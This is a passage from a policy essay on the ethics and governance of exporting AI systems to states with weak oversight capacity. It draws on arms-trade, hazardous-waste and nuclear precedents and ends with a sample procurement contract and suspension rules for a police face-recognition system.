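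Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose closing the gap by having a person of high enough standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. If the defence minister did this, the victims' families would know whom to blame, but the minister still could not repair the model. A supplier with a strong bargaining position would also make sure that the recipient's minister accepted this responsibility instead of its own chief executive. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more optimistic about such gaps in general. That optimism is easier to share when someone compensates the victims and repairs the machine despite the gap.

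Dozens of people contributed to the strike on the minibus, including those who labelled the training data, and most could say that their part was tiny. The philosopher Jonathan Glover answered this excuse in a 1975 essay, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, so no bandit noticeably harms any villager. The villagers still go hungry, and Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager.

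The minibus case differs because each party could have prevented all eleven deaths on its own. The company could have tested the system on local video, the licensing officials could have refused the sale, and the captain could have waited for a clearer picture. Each can therefore be fully responsible for the deaths, and blaming one does not reduce the others' responsibility.

People do not always judge this way. In experiments described in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a developer that had ignored its safety tests for profit about the same as one that had never run any. That fits the view that a supplier cannot escape responsibility by choosing not to test. But participants held the human user less responsible when the story included a developer. An army could exploit this by blaming its own carelessness on a foreign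 company.

### Is it paternalistic to refuse?

The army's government might defend the purchase with an argument of its own:

1. A state may accept risks on behalf of its people in return for benefits.
2. A supplier that refuses to sell because the state cannot oversee the system overrides that choice and withholds the benefits.
3. Refusal therefore wrongs the state and its people.

There is some case for supplying governments that cannot oversee the system. Rich governments also use AI that they cannot fully examine, and they would resent a foreign company telling them they were not ready for it. Abungu and colleagues expect rich countries to get most of the productivity gains from AI because they have better infrastructure and more skilled workers. If suppliers sold only to governments with strong oversight, the gap between rich and poor countries would probably widen.

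Refusing to supply a system could even lead to more deaths. Simpson and Müller compare the danger a robot poses to civilians with the danger human soldiers pose. A new dam might burst and drown the villagers below it, but it still makes them safer if floods used to drown more of them. By this reasoning, the army may use an imperfect targeting aid if fewer civilians die than when captains work without it, provided the risk is as low as technically feasible.

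The army cannot tell whether its untested system meets these conditions, and its ignorance also weakens its consent. People can validly consent to risks that nobody can yet measure, as volunteers do in the first human trial of a drug, but researchers have to tell them what is unknown, monitor their health and let them leave at any time. A ministry's consent would carry similar weight if the supplier disclosed what it had not tested, someone monitored the results, and the ministry could stop safely. The army consented without any of these protections.

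The minister who accepts the risk from the drone is also unlikely to face it. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman to explain why a good average result may not justify a risk to those who bear it. In the example, each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die.

| Policy | Risk to 19 million people | Risk to the other million | Expected deaths |
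|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million | 1 in 100,000 | 11 |

The last policy saves the most lives but makes a minority five times as likely to die as before. A face-recognition system could likewise reduce wrongful arrests in a city as a whole while increasing them for one ethnic group. The majority cannot consent to this added risk on the minority's behalf.

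A government may also intend to use the system against some of the people it claims to speak for. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) describes the state as both a protector of Africans from harmful AI and a source of the harm. During Kenya's 2024 protests against a tax bill, organised networks of accounts promoted pro-government hashtags with AI-generated images, and the government ordered an internet shutdown. That government's consent to a surveillance system would mean little to the protesters. But a foreign company does not represent them either, and it may be wrong about what they want.

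The charge of paternalism is therefore a good objection to a policy of supplying no weak states, but a poor objection to setting conditions. A company that requires a local test before delivery gives the government information and lets it decide. The government could fairly complain if the company required tests only from poor customers, or charged them more for the tests than they could afford.

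### When is "someone else will sell it" true?

The licensing officials' other defence makes the buyer's competence irrelevant:

1. If this supplier refuses, another will sell the recipient an equivalent system.
2. Refusing would therefore prevent no harm.
3. It is not wrong to do something that makes no difference to the harm.
4. So it is not wrong to supply the system.

Glover considers British arms sales to South Africa under apartheid and a scientist offered a job developing chemical weapons. He largely accepts the third premise because he thinks consequences decide what is right. But he doubts that such acts make as little difference as people suppose. A scientist who turns the job down can do something more useful, may make the work less respectable, and can campaign against it without hypocrisy. Each refusal can also make others more likely, just as each person who sells a collapsing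 currency makes others less willing to hold it. Glover admits, though, that these effects will not always be large enough to outweigh the reasons for taking part.

Many people would reject the third premise instead. Glover names this response after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that people who refuse to take part in wrongdoing may leave others worse off by refusing. This objection is strong where taking part would save someone, but it does not help a company whose only reason for selling is profit.

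Politicians often assert the first premise without evidence. When Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at protesters in 2014, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said that they "could buy CS gas from the US". Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, argues that the existence of another willing seller is not enough to establish the premise. An exporter would also need to know whether the rival can deliver the same quantity at the same time, whether its government might refuse a licence, and what it would charge. A cheaper British offer could leave an oppressive government with money for more weapons. Britain also sometimes issues open licences that set no limit on quantity, and Christensen points out that a government can't know its sales make no difference if it doesn't know how much it has allowed to be exported.

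Christensen also argues that arming an oppressive government insults its victims by suggesting that they do not matter. Only one country can fill a given order, but, as he notes in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, several can make offers or invite the regime to arms fairs, and each adds an insult. The argument is less persuasive when the recipient is an army trying to obey the law. Even then, the farm workers' families could reasonably feel insulted that nobody thought their roads worth testing.

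Evidence from the arms trade suggests that buyers can replace simple weapons much more easily than complicated ones. Many countries make rifles, but the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) explains that an air force changing its fighters also needs new spare parts, training and maintenance. When the United States cut off Pakistan during the Cold War, Pakistan bought more from China, but mostly small arms and other less advanced equipment. Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme after buying Russian air defences, yet it kept pressing Washington for F-16s. The report relies on a literature review and these two cases, so it does not show how often buyers switch suppliers. It also notes that American officials who use the excuse that someone else would make the sale undercut their own claim that arms sales bring influence.

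A buyer has a substitute if an open-weight model does the job equally well and the buyer can run it. Several companies' models can summarise disability claims. Replacing a targeting aid built for a particular drone would be harder, and even the Pentagon needed about six months to move most of its classified work from one model to others.

A seller's behaviour helps to show whether the claim that a rival would make the sale anyway is its real reason or an excuse. If it is the real reason, the company should be able to name the rival and the product, and it should drop the sale if the rival withdraws. Even if the rival is real, that does not excuse the company for skipping the test on local roads. Insisting on a test might drive away a buyer who did not care about civilians, but this army did not want to bomb farm workers and would probably have welcomed the test.

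### Hazardous waste: the exporter's duty

Some laws already require those who take on something dangerous to be able to manage it. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to carry it out. That duty falls on the user, whereas the law on hazardous waste puts a duty on the exporting state.

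In 1988 Nigerians discovered thousands of drums of toxic waste from Italy in a yard in the port of Koko. The yard's owner, who was receiving about $100 a month in rent, had consented in a sense, but he did not know what was in the drums. This and similar scandals led governments to adopt the Basel Convention in 1989, and it took effect in 1992.

Under the convention, the exporting state must notify the importing state, which must agree in writing before the waste can leave. Even with this consent, the exporting state must stop the shipment if it has "reason to believe" that the importer will not manage the waste in an environmentally sound way. The country that produced the waste has a duty to require sound management, and it can never transfer that duty to the importing country. If the contractor cannot dispose of the waste as agreed, and nobody finds another sound way to do so, the exporting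 state must make sure that the exporter takes it back.

The officials who licensed the targeting aid would have broken a similar rule for AI, because they had reason to believe that the army could not manage it. They would probably not have been liable under the law on complicity, since they did not know that the aid confused pipes with guns. Under the rule, a government's consent would also not be enough to make supplying it a system permissible.

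The convention has made it much riskier to dump waste under an open contract, and its take-back rule sometimes works. In 2019 Canada took back 69 containers of rubbish that a Canadian company had shipped to the Philippines about five years earlier, labelled as plastic for recycling. Nobody knows how much dumping the convention has prevented, because illegal shipments rarely appear in official statistics and many countries report late or not at all. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it.

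Exporters often evade the rules by calling waste something else. Researchers who examined used electronics arriving in Lagos in 2015 and 2016 found that at least 19 per cent did not work. Since January 2025 exporters have needed the importing country's consent for all electronic waste, whether or not it is hazardous, but inspectors still have to tell a broken computer from a working second-hand one.

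The convention also did not prevent a disaster in Abidjan. In 2006 the *Probo Koala*, a tanker chartered by the trading company Trafigura, began unloading chemical waste in Amsterdam. After the treatment firm there raised its price, the ship reloaded the waste and eventually carried it to Côte d'Ivoire. A local contractor dumped it around Abidjan. The contractor had recently been licensed, but the licence did not prove it was competent to handle the waste. More than 100,000 people sought medical help, and the Ivorian authorities attributed at least 15 deaths to the waste, which Trafigura disputes. Trafigura paid the Ivorian government about $200 million without admitting liability, and a Dutch court later fined it €1 million for the illegal export.

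In 1995 the parties agreed on a stricter amendment, which took effect only in 2019. It bans rich countries that accept it from sending hazardous waste to poorer ones. A ban is easier to enforce than a judgement about each importer's competence, but it prevents recyclers in poorer countries from importing some waste they could handle safely.

A ban of that kind would be much harder to justify for AI. Countries usually have to pay others to take their waste, so a country that is refused it loses little except the fee, while a welfare ministry may badly need the model that summarises its claims. Chemists also know how to treat most hazardous waste, and an inspector can check whether a plant has the right equipment, but there is less agreement about what competent oversight of a general-purpose model requires. A returned container can do no more harm in the country that rejected it, but withdrawing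 an AI system can hurt the people who depend on it.

### Nuclear power: the regulator comes first

Countries buy nuclear reactors for the electricity, so reactors are closer to AI in this respect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear technology, published its "Milestones" approach for countries new to nuclear power in 2007. It divides preparation into three phases and covers 19 subjects, including law, staff, emergency planning and waste. A country should understand the commitment it would be making by the end of the first phase, be ready to negotiate for a plant by the end of the second, and be ready to operate one by the end of the third. The process usually takes 10 to 15 years, during which the country must set up a regulator that can license the reactor, inspect it and order its shutdown.

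The United Arab Emirates largely followed this order. It created its nuclear regulator in 2009, a few months before it chose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors, and hired a former senior American regulator to run it. The first reactor was due to start in 2017 but did not start until 2020, partly because its operators needed more preparation. The Emirates could afford to hire foreign experts and wait, but a poorer country might have faced more pressure to start the reactor sooner.

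The IAEA sends experts to review a newcomer's preparations if the government invites them, but it cannot forbid the government to start a reactor. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its members to maintain a regulator with enough authority, competence, money and staff, but it sets no penalties and relies on criticism from other members. Iran had not joined when it began operating its Russian-built reactor at Bushehr in 2011. That year, several reactor makers adopted voluntary principles under which a seller should first judge whether the customer's country has, or is building, the laws and institutions it needs.

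A country that receives a nuclear plant still needs its own regulator, even if the supplier runs the plant. A subsidiary of Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, is to own and operate the plant it has been building at Akkuyu in Turkey, an arrangement similar to managed on-site deployment of AI, but Turkey must still license and inspect the plant. Nuclear law is a less helpful model for compensating victims, because the main liability treaties direct their claims to the plant's operator and shield its suppliers.

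Nuclear suppliers also have a selfish reason for caution. An accident at one plant can spread radiation across borders and turn voters in other countries against reactors, as Chernobyl did in 1986. When an AI targeting aid kills farm workers or a welfare model misses evidence, the harm usually stays in the recipient's country, and the supplier may not lose any other customers.

The nuclear timetable would not suit AI either. A country can spend ten years preparing for a reactor that will run for sixty, but a supplier would retire an AI model long before a ministry had finished ten years of preparation. A nuclear regulator can also concentrate on a few plants, whereas a government may use hundreds of AI systems. Requiring a competent inspector before first use would be reasonable for a system that helps an army choose whom to bomb, but excessive for one that sorts the post.

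## Which arrangements could give a weak recipient real oversight?

An army buying a targeting aid usually has no equivalent of a nuclear regulator, and a welfare ministry with three engineers could not create one before the model arrived. Researchers have proposed several ways to provide the missing oversight, but few have been tried. The table compares them by which power they restore to the recipient, who pays, what the supplier must reveal and how they can fail.

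| Arrangement | Power restored | Who pays | What the supplier reveals | How it can fail | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | All three, on paper | Recipient, through the price | Functions, limits, test records, coming updates | A small buyer cannot get the terms, or cannot check them | Partly in use |
| Pooled regional testing | Audit | Member states and donors | The system, under controlled conditions | Members stop paying or distrust each other | Proposal |
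| Test kit bundled with the export | Audit | Exporter, recipient or supplier state | Enough access to run tests, but not the weights | The seller's side chooses the tests | Proposal |
| Auditor answerable to both sides | Audit | Supplier, or both | Code, logs and training records, to the auditor only | The auditor examines something other than the running system | Tried with telecoms equipment |
| Help from an AI security institute | Audit | The institute's government | Whatever access the institute can obtain | The institute puts its own government first | Some joint tests |
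| Open-weight model | All three, given staff and computers | Recipient | Weights, but seldom the training data | Nobody patches the system or watches its use | In use |
| Staged deployment | Audit and safe stop | Recipient | Version numbers and scores | Managers widen the system's authority too soon | Pilots in use; binding tests a proposal |

### What a contract can secure

A buyer usually has the most bargaining power just before it signs. In *Toward Verifiable Controls on AI-Enabled Weapons in Africa* (2026), a brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, George Gor and Kofi Yeboah list terms that African states could demand. According to The Future Society, where Gor works, the terms would require suppliers to declare a weapon's autonomous functions and targeting limits, share their test evidence, and report incidents and significant changes.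 The buyer would check the claims at delivery and after updates, and could suspend or end the contract if they proved false.

A declaration of limits might have saved the farm workers in the hypothetical air strike. If the company had been required to list where it had tested the targeting aid, the army would have learned, without needing an engineer, that its own roads were not on the list.

Argüello also says buyers should settle who investigates an incident and whether they could leave without losing a vital capability. Argüello wants international bodies to prepare model clauses, which would save a small ministry the cost of hiring specialist lawyers.

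Some suppliers already offer frozen versions. A small ministry can get Microsoft's 18-month freeze because it is a standard term, but it has little hope of negotiating the control that the Pentagon had over Claude. A freeze could also delay urgent repairs, such as fixing a flaw that lets intruders read claimants' files. The contract could therefore allow immediate security repairs to the surrounding software but require notice and a trial before any change to the model, its settings or its hidden instructions.

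Continued service is harder to guarantee. A supplier can promise a year's notice, but it will stop if its government orders it to, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Buyers of ordinary software sometimes protect themselves through *escrow*, in which the supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws. For AI, the deposit would also have to include the weights and everything needed to run them. A company whose main asset is its weights will resist this, and its government may treat the deposit as an export that needs a licence. The ministry should therefore insist on the deposit, and any licence, before the system goes into service. It should also have the agent start the deposited system once a year, because an untested copy may lack a vital file.

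The main weakness of all these terms is that suppliers can refuse them. Turkey controls nearly two-thirds of the world market for armed drones, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?*, so a single African army can't easily threaten to buy elsewhere. Gor and Yeboah therefore want the African Union and regional economic communities to coordinate common terms. A supplier willing to lose one small customer might reconsider if refusing the terms meant losing twenty. Zawya's *Why no African country will be self-sufficient in AI* similarly argues for coordinated buying of civilian systems.

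### Sharing the testers

An army gains little from a right to test AI systems if it has no one who can test them. Gor and Yeboah propose regional assessors who would examine sensitive systems under controlled access, which might mean working in a guarded room where they could run trials but not copy anything. They also propose protected channels for reporting targeting errors, unauthorised uses and safeguards that do not work.

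Sharing saves money on the part of a test that is the same everywhere:

cost per country = shared cost ÷ number of countries + local cost

Suppose it costs $600,000 to build the test equipment and study the software, and $100,000 to collect and label video from one country's roads. A country acting alone would pay $700,000. If six members split the first cost, each would pay $200,000 in total, and if twelve did, each would pay $150,000. Each member would still have to pay the $100,000 for its own video, because a targeting aid that works in a Kenyan city may mistake pipes for guns in the Sahel. The members also have to run the same version of the software, or the shared part of the test will not apply to all of them.

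Armies may be reluctant to let neighbours test their weapons. An assessor who finds that a targeting aid cannot recognise vehicles under a certain kind of netting also learns how to hide vehicles from it. Assessors could tell other members only whether a system passed or failed, but those members would then have to trust a result they could not examine. Pooled testing should be easier for welfare software or face matching, where knowing about a fault is less useful to an enemy.

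Gor and Yeboah's precedent is the African Commission on Nuclear Energy (AFCONE), which oversees the treaty that keeps Africa free of nuclear weapons. It shows that African states can create a joint body to oversee a dangerous technology, but also that this can take a long time. Ratifying the treaty took more than a decade, until 2009, according to The Loop's *Africa’s disarmament experience holds lessons for a stalled nuclear debate*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says AFCONE still needs more money from African governments, and that the treaty has no mechanism for on-site checks of its ban on stationing or testing nuclear weapons. In February 2026 AFCONE signed an agreement with the African Union and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency to build expertise in nuclear regulation and safety, according to Nuclear News' *New tripartite agreement aims for nuclear advancements in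 Africa* (2026).

AFCONE also did not have to train its own inspectors, because the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear material in its member states. Regional AI assessors would have no such partner and would have to start almost from nothing.

Money may be a bigger obstacle than law. In a submission to the UN, the African Observatory on Responsible AI describes a cycle in which African AI governance projects start from scratch, run out of funds and collapse. It suggests attaching new work to existing institutions, which seems sensible for a test centre too. iAfrica reports that most regional offices in the African Union's conflict early-warning system lack the technical capacity to use AI tools, so they would be a poor place to put the centre.

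Testing also needs someone with the power to act on the results. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, proposes a continental licensing regime for imported AI surveillance technology. The African Union's committee of intelligence and security services would help enforce it. Those services have the necessary expertise and access, but they are also among the most likely buyers of the technology.

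### Help from the supplier's side

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is an American think tank that wants the United States to sell more AI abroad. In its response to a Commerce Department consultation in December 2025, it proposed adding a "Sovereign Evaluations Toolkit" to export packages. The kit would include computers for running the model, along with software for running standard tests, such as attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and for checking compliance with local law. Confidential computing would let the buyer test a closed model on its own premises without seeing the weights, and help it confirm that the version it tested is the one it will use.

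The exporter would probably include the cost in its price, though IFP suggests that federal agencies could help pay if Congress gave them more money. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would design the specification. Its standard tests would be useful, but the welfare ministry would have to write its own test of whether a model leaves out evidence when it summarises disability claims in the country's second language.

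IFP also recommends cloud services run by American companies, partly because the provider can revoke access. A ministry could therefore use the kit to confirm that its model works well and still lose access to it overnight. The proposal's strength is that it gives the supplier state a commercial reason to help the recipient, since a buyer that can check an American model may be more willing to choose it over a Chinese one. It remains a proposal, and the Commerce Department's call for pre-set export packages did not require such a kit.

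An outside auditor could see more than a buyer with a test kit. Britain tried this with telecoms equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff examined its code for the British government. From 2014 a board led by a senior British cyber-security official supervised the work. Although Huawei paid the centre's staff, in 2018 and 2019 the board reported serious problems in the company's engineering and said it could give only limited assurance about the security risks. But the centre struggled to confirm that the code it had inspected was the code running in British networks, and an auditor of a hosted AI model could easily have the same trouble.

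Britain had its own experts to direct the work and could threaten to exclude Huawei, as it eventually did. A weaker recipient could ask for a jointly chosen auditor whom neither side could dismiss alone. Both sides would pay the fee in advance and receive the findings on the same day. The auditor could read the supplier's trade secrets and the recipient's secret target lists without passing either to the other side. Such an auditor might have settled the dispute between Paragon and the Italian intelligence agencies, but only if the agencies had wanted it settled. The supplier state's law could also obstruct an audit. Under the American order of June 2026, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a foreign auditor use Fable 5.

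Government institutes that test AI could lend recipients staff or tools. Britain's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a program for running evaluations, but a ministry using it still needs people who can choose the tests and interpret the scores. Segun and colleagues list institutes in North America, Europe and Asia, and propose one for Africa.

In 2025, members of an international network of these institutes, including Kenya, jointly tested two publicly available models in ten languages, among them Kiswahili. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The testers used both humans and AI models to grade the answers, and the two sometimes disagreed, so a ministry should not leave the grading to AI alone. The exercise produced evidence that would have been expensive for Kenya to gather alone, but it did not test any system that a particular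 ministry was about to buy. An institute in a supplier state might also hesitate to tell a foreign army about every weakness in a product from its own country.

### Running an open-weight model

A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers cannot be cut off remotely, and it can test, freeze or retrain the model without permission. The main drawbacks are that it has to pay for the computers and look after them itself.

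Suppose hosted access to the claims-summarising model costs $30,000 a year. To run an open model itself, the ministry buys two servers at $300,000 each, one of them a spare. Over an expected life of four years, the servers cost $150,000 a year, and engineers and electricity add $180,000. Running its own model therefore costs the ministry $330,000 a year, which is $300,000 more than hosted access.

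The extra cost is in effect an insurance premium. A permanent cut-off would cost the ministry $12 million, as calculated earlier, so the premium is worth paying if the chance of a cut-off is above 2.5 per cent a year. If the likelier event is an 18-day suspension like the one in June 2026, the loss at $100,000 a day is $1.8 million, and the chance would have to exceed about 17 per cent a year. These thresholds optimistically assume that the open model does the job equally well and that the ministry's own servers never fail. A cheaper compromise is to use the hosted model every day and keep a tested open model ready for emergencies, either on rented computers or on a smaller machine that can handle only the urgent claims.

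Many governments would struggle to find the computers. Only 33 countries had any public cloud AI computing capacity in mid-2025, according to IFP. Africa has 2 per cent of the world's data centres, according to the Stimson Center (2026). The African Observatory wants a global fund to pay for computing in poorer countries, particularly fragile states. Several countries could share a data centre, but ministries outside the host country would then depend on the host government.

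Chinese companies sell a ready-made alternative. IFP describes "all-in-one" packages that combine hardware, software and an open model such as DeepSeek or Qwen, and keep the customer's data on its premises. These packages make an open model much easier to install. Most buyers are in China, but Huawei and iFlytek advertise sales of one package to nearly 70 other countries. If the seller also maintains the system, though, the ministry has bought a managed on-site deployment and should ask who can log in to it.

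The ministry also gives up the host's automatic repairs. If the developer of an open model publishes a better version, the ministry has to notice, test and install it. The developer also can't see how the ministry uses the model, which protects claimants' privacy but removes a possible check on abuse. The honest welfare ministry gains more from this independence than it loses, if it has engineers. The same independence may endanger people whom a repressive government wants to watch.

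### Widening a system's authority in stages

A recipient can limit the damage from an undiscovered fault by giving the system almost no authority at first. The welfare ministry might start by running the model without showing clerks its summaries. Clerks would then use the summaries but still read every claim in full. Later they would read only the summaries, except for a random sample of claims that they would still read in full. Eventually the model might approve simple claims itself.

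The model should have to pass a test before each stage of deployment. To show that it leaves out vital evidence in fewer than 1 in 1,000 claims, clerks would have to check about 3,000 claims without finding such a failure, by the 3/n rule. At 20 minutes per claim, that is 1,000 hours of work, which six full-time clerks could finish in about a month. The contract must require the supplier to leave the model unchanged during that month, because a ministry whose model changed every few weeks would never get beyond the early stages.

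The ministry should have to pass tests too. Argüello argues that states should be able to evaluate and supervise a military AI system before they get access to sensitive capabilities. The welfare ministry could run two tests before its clerks stop reading full claims. It could hide errors in 20 summaries and see whether the clerks catch at least 18, then cut off the model for a day and see whether an office can cope without it. If the ministry later failed either test, it would go back a stage.

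Moving the system back is the step most likely to fail. By then the ministry may have reassigned the clerks, and its managers will have promised faster decisions. Somebody outside the department, such as the state's auditors, should therefore have the power to move it back. Government pilots with no fixed test for expansion tend to expand when people get used to them.

### What governments agreed at the UN in 2026

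Diplomats discussed military AI at length in 2026 but agreed on very little that would help a recipient inspect what it buys. In June, UN members held their first general exchange on the subject in Geneva, which the United States did not attend. Topics included the gap in capacity between advanced military powers and other states, according to Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026). Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that participants largely agreed more talks would be useful but reached no consensus on measures, and that Russia firmly opposed binding ones. Most participants wanted a permanent UN process, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

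During the meeting, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, whose tasks include capacity-building. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, have contributed money, and that the institute is drafting voluntary guidelines for companies. A centre like this could write model clauses or train test officers, but this one is too new to judge.

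On 30 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution on military AI, supported by 171 states, that provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible use (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). Three weeks later, separate negotiations on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing anyone to binding rules (Associated Press, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Those negotiations work by consensus, so a single country can block a deal.

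Countries were more divided over civilian AI. On 25 November, another committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

None of these decisions requires a supplier to show a customer its test results. That strengthens Gor and Yeboah's case for using contracts, which African states can change without waiting for a treaty. The next summit on responsible military AI, which Kenya will host in April 2027, would be a good occasion for buyers to agree on common terms.

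### A sample contract for the police force

The following example terms would suit the hypothetical police force buying face-recognition software from abroad. A lawyer would need to adapt them.

1. **Functions and limits.** The supplier lists everything the system can do, every way anyone can reach it remotely, and the conditions in which the supplier has tested it. Any function missing from the list is a breach.
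2. **Testing.** The force, the state auditor and a laboratory of their choice may test the system at any time with their own pictures, see its scores and publish the error rates.
3. **Pass mark.** The system flags no more than 1 in 10,000 innocent passers-by in each main ethnic group, and recognises at least 80 per cent of wanted people.
4. **Changes.** The supplier gives 60 days' notice of a new model and runs the old one alongside it. It may make urgent security repairs at once but must report them within 24 hours. Only the force may change the threshold.
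5. **Incidents.** The supplier reports any serious fault within 72 hours, including faults that other customers discover.
6. **Deposit.** Before the system goes into service, the supplier deposits a working copy with a neutral agent, who tests it every year. The agent releases it to the force if the supplier withdraws for any reason other than proven misuse.
7. **Fallback.** The force keeps enough officers who can compare faces by eye and holds a one-day drill every three months.
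8. **Exit.** The supplier returns the watchlist in a common format within five days, then deletes its copies.

The contract also has to say who can suspend the system, because an officer who must first persuade the chief of police will probably wait too long.

| Who may suspend | On what evidence | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Duty technician | Scores on 500 fixed pictures change without notice | The system stays off until the supplier explains the change and the force repeats its test |
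| Duty commander | Officers arrest someone after a false match | The system stays off for up to 72 hours while the state auditor reads the log |
| State auditor | The system wrongly flags 30 or more people from one group in a month, for every 200,000 innocent passers-by in that group | The system stays off until it passes a new test; the force pays no fees meanwhile |
| Supplier | A jointly chosen auditor confirms that the force used the system for a forbidden purpose | The force has 14 days to stop the misuse before the supplier suspends service |

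The figure of 30 allows for chance. A system that only just met the pass mark would wrongly flag about 20 people per 200,000. It would reach 30 by chance in about 2 per cent of months, or roughly once every four years. A system with twice the permitted error rate would do so in about 96 per cent. The auditor should count each person once, because a commuter who resembles a wanted man might set off an alert every morning.

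The biased system described earlier, which met the limit overall but flagged a minority at ten times everyone else's rate, would wrongly flag about 105 of every 200,000 people in that minority. The auditor could suspend it in the second week. The chief of police could not overrule the auditor, even if investigators complained about losing leads.

The auditor would still rely on officers to record false alerts honestly, and would need one competent statistician and some patient clerks to estimate each group's share of passers-by from a sample of video. Many weak states could afford that. The contract can't stop the supplier's government from ordering a cut-off. It can only ensure that the force has a deposited copy, or officers who can do the work by eye.

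The supplier may reject half of this. If so, the force should give up the deposit before it gives up testing, the fallback or the return of its watchlist. Other companies sell face matchers, so a force that can detect a fault and leave safely can buy from one of them. An army should rank the deposit higher if it is buying the only targeting aid that fits its drones.
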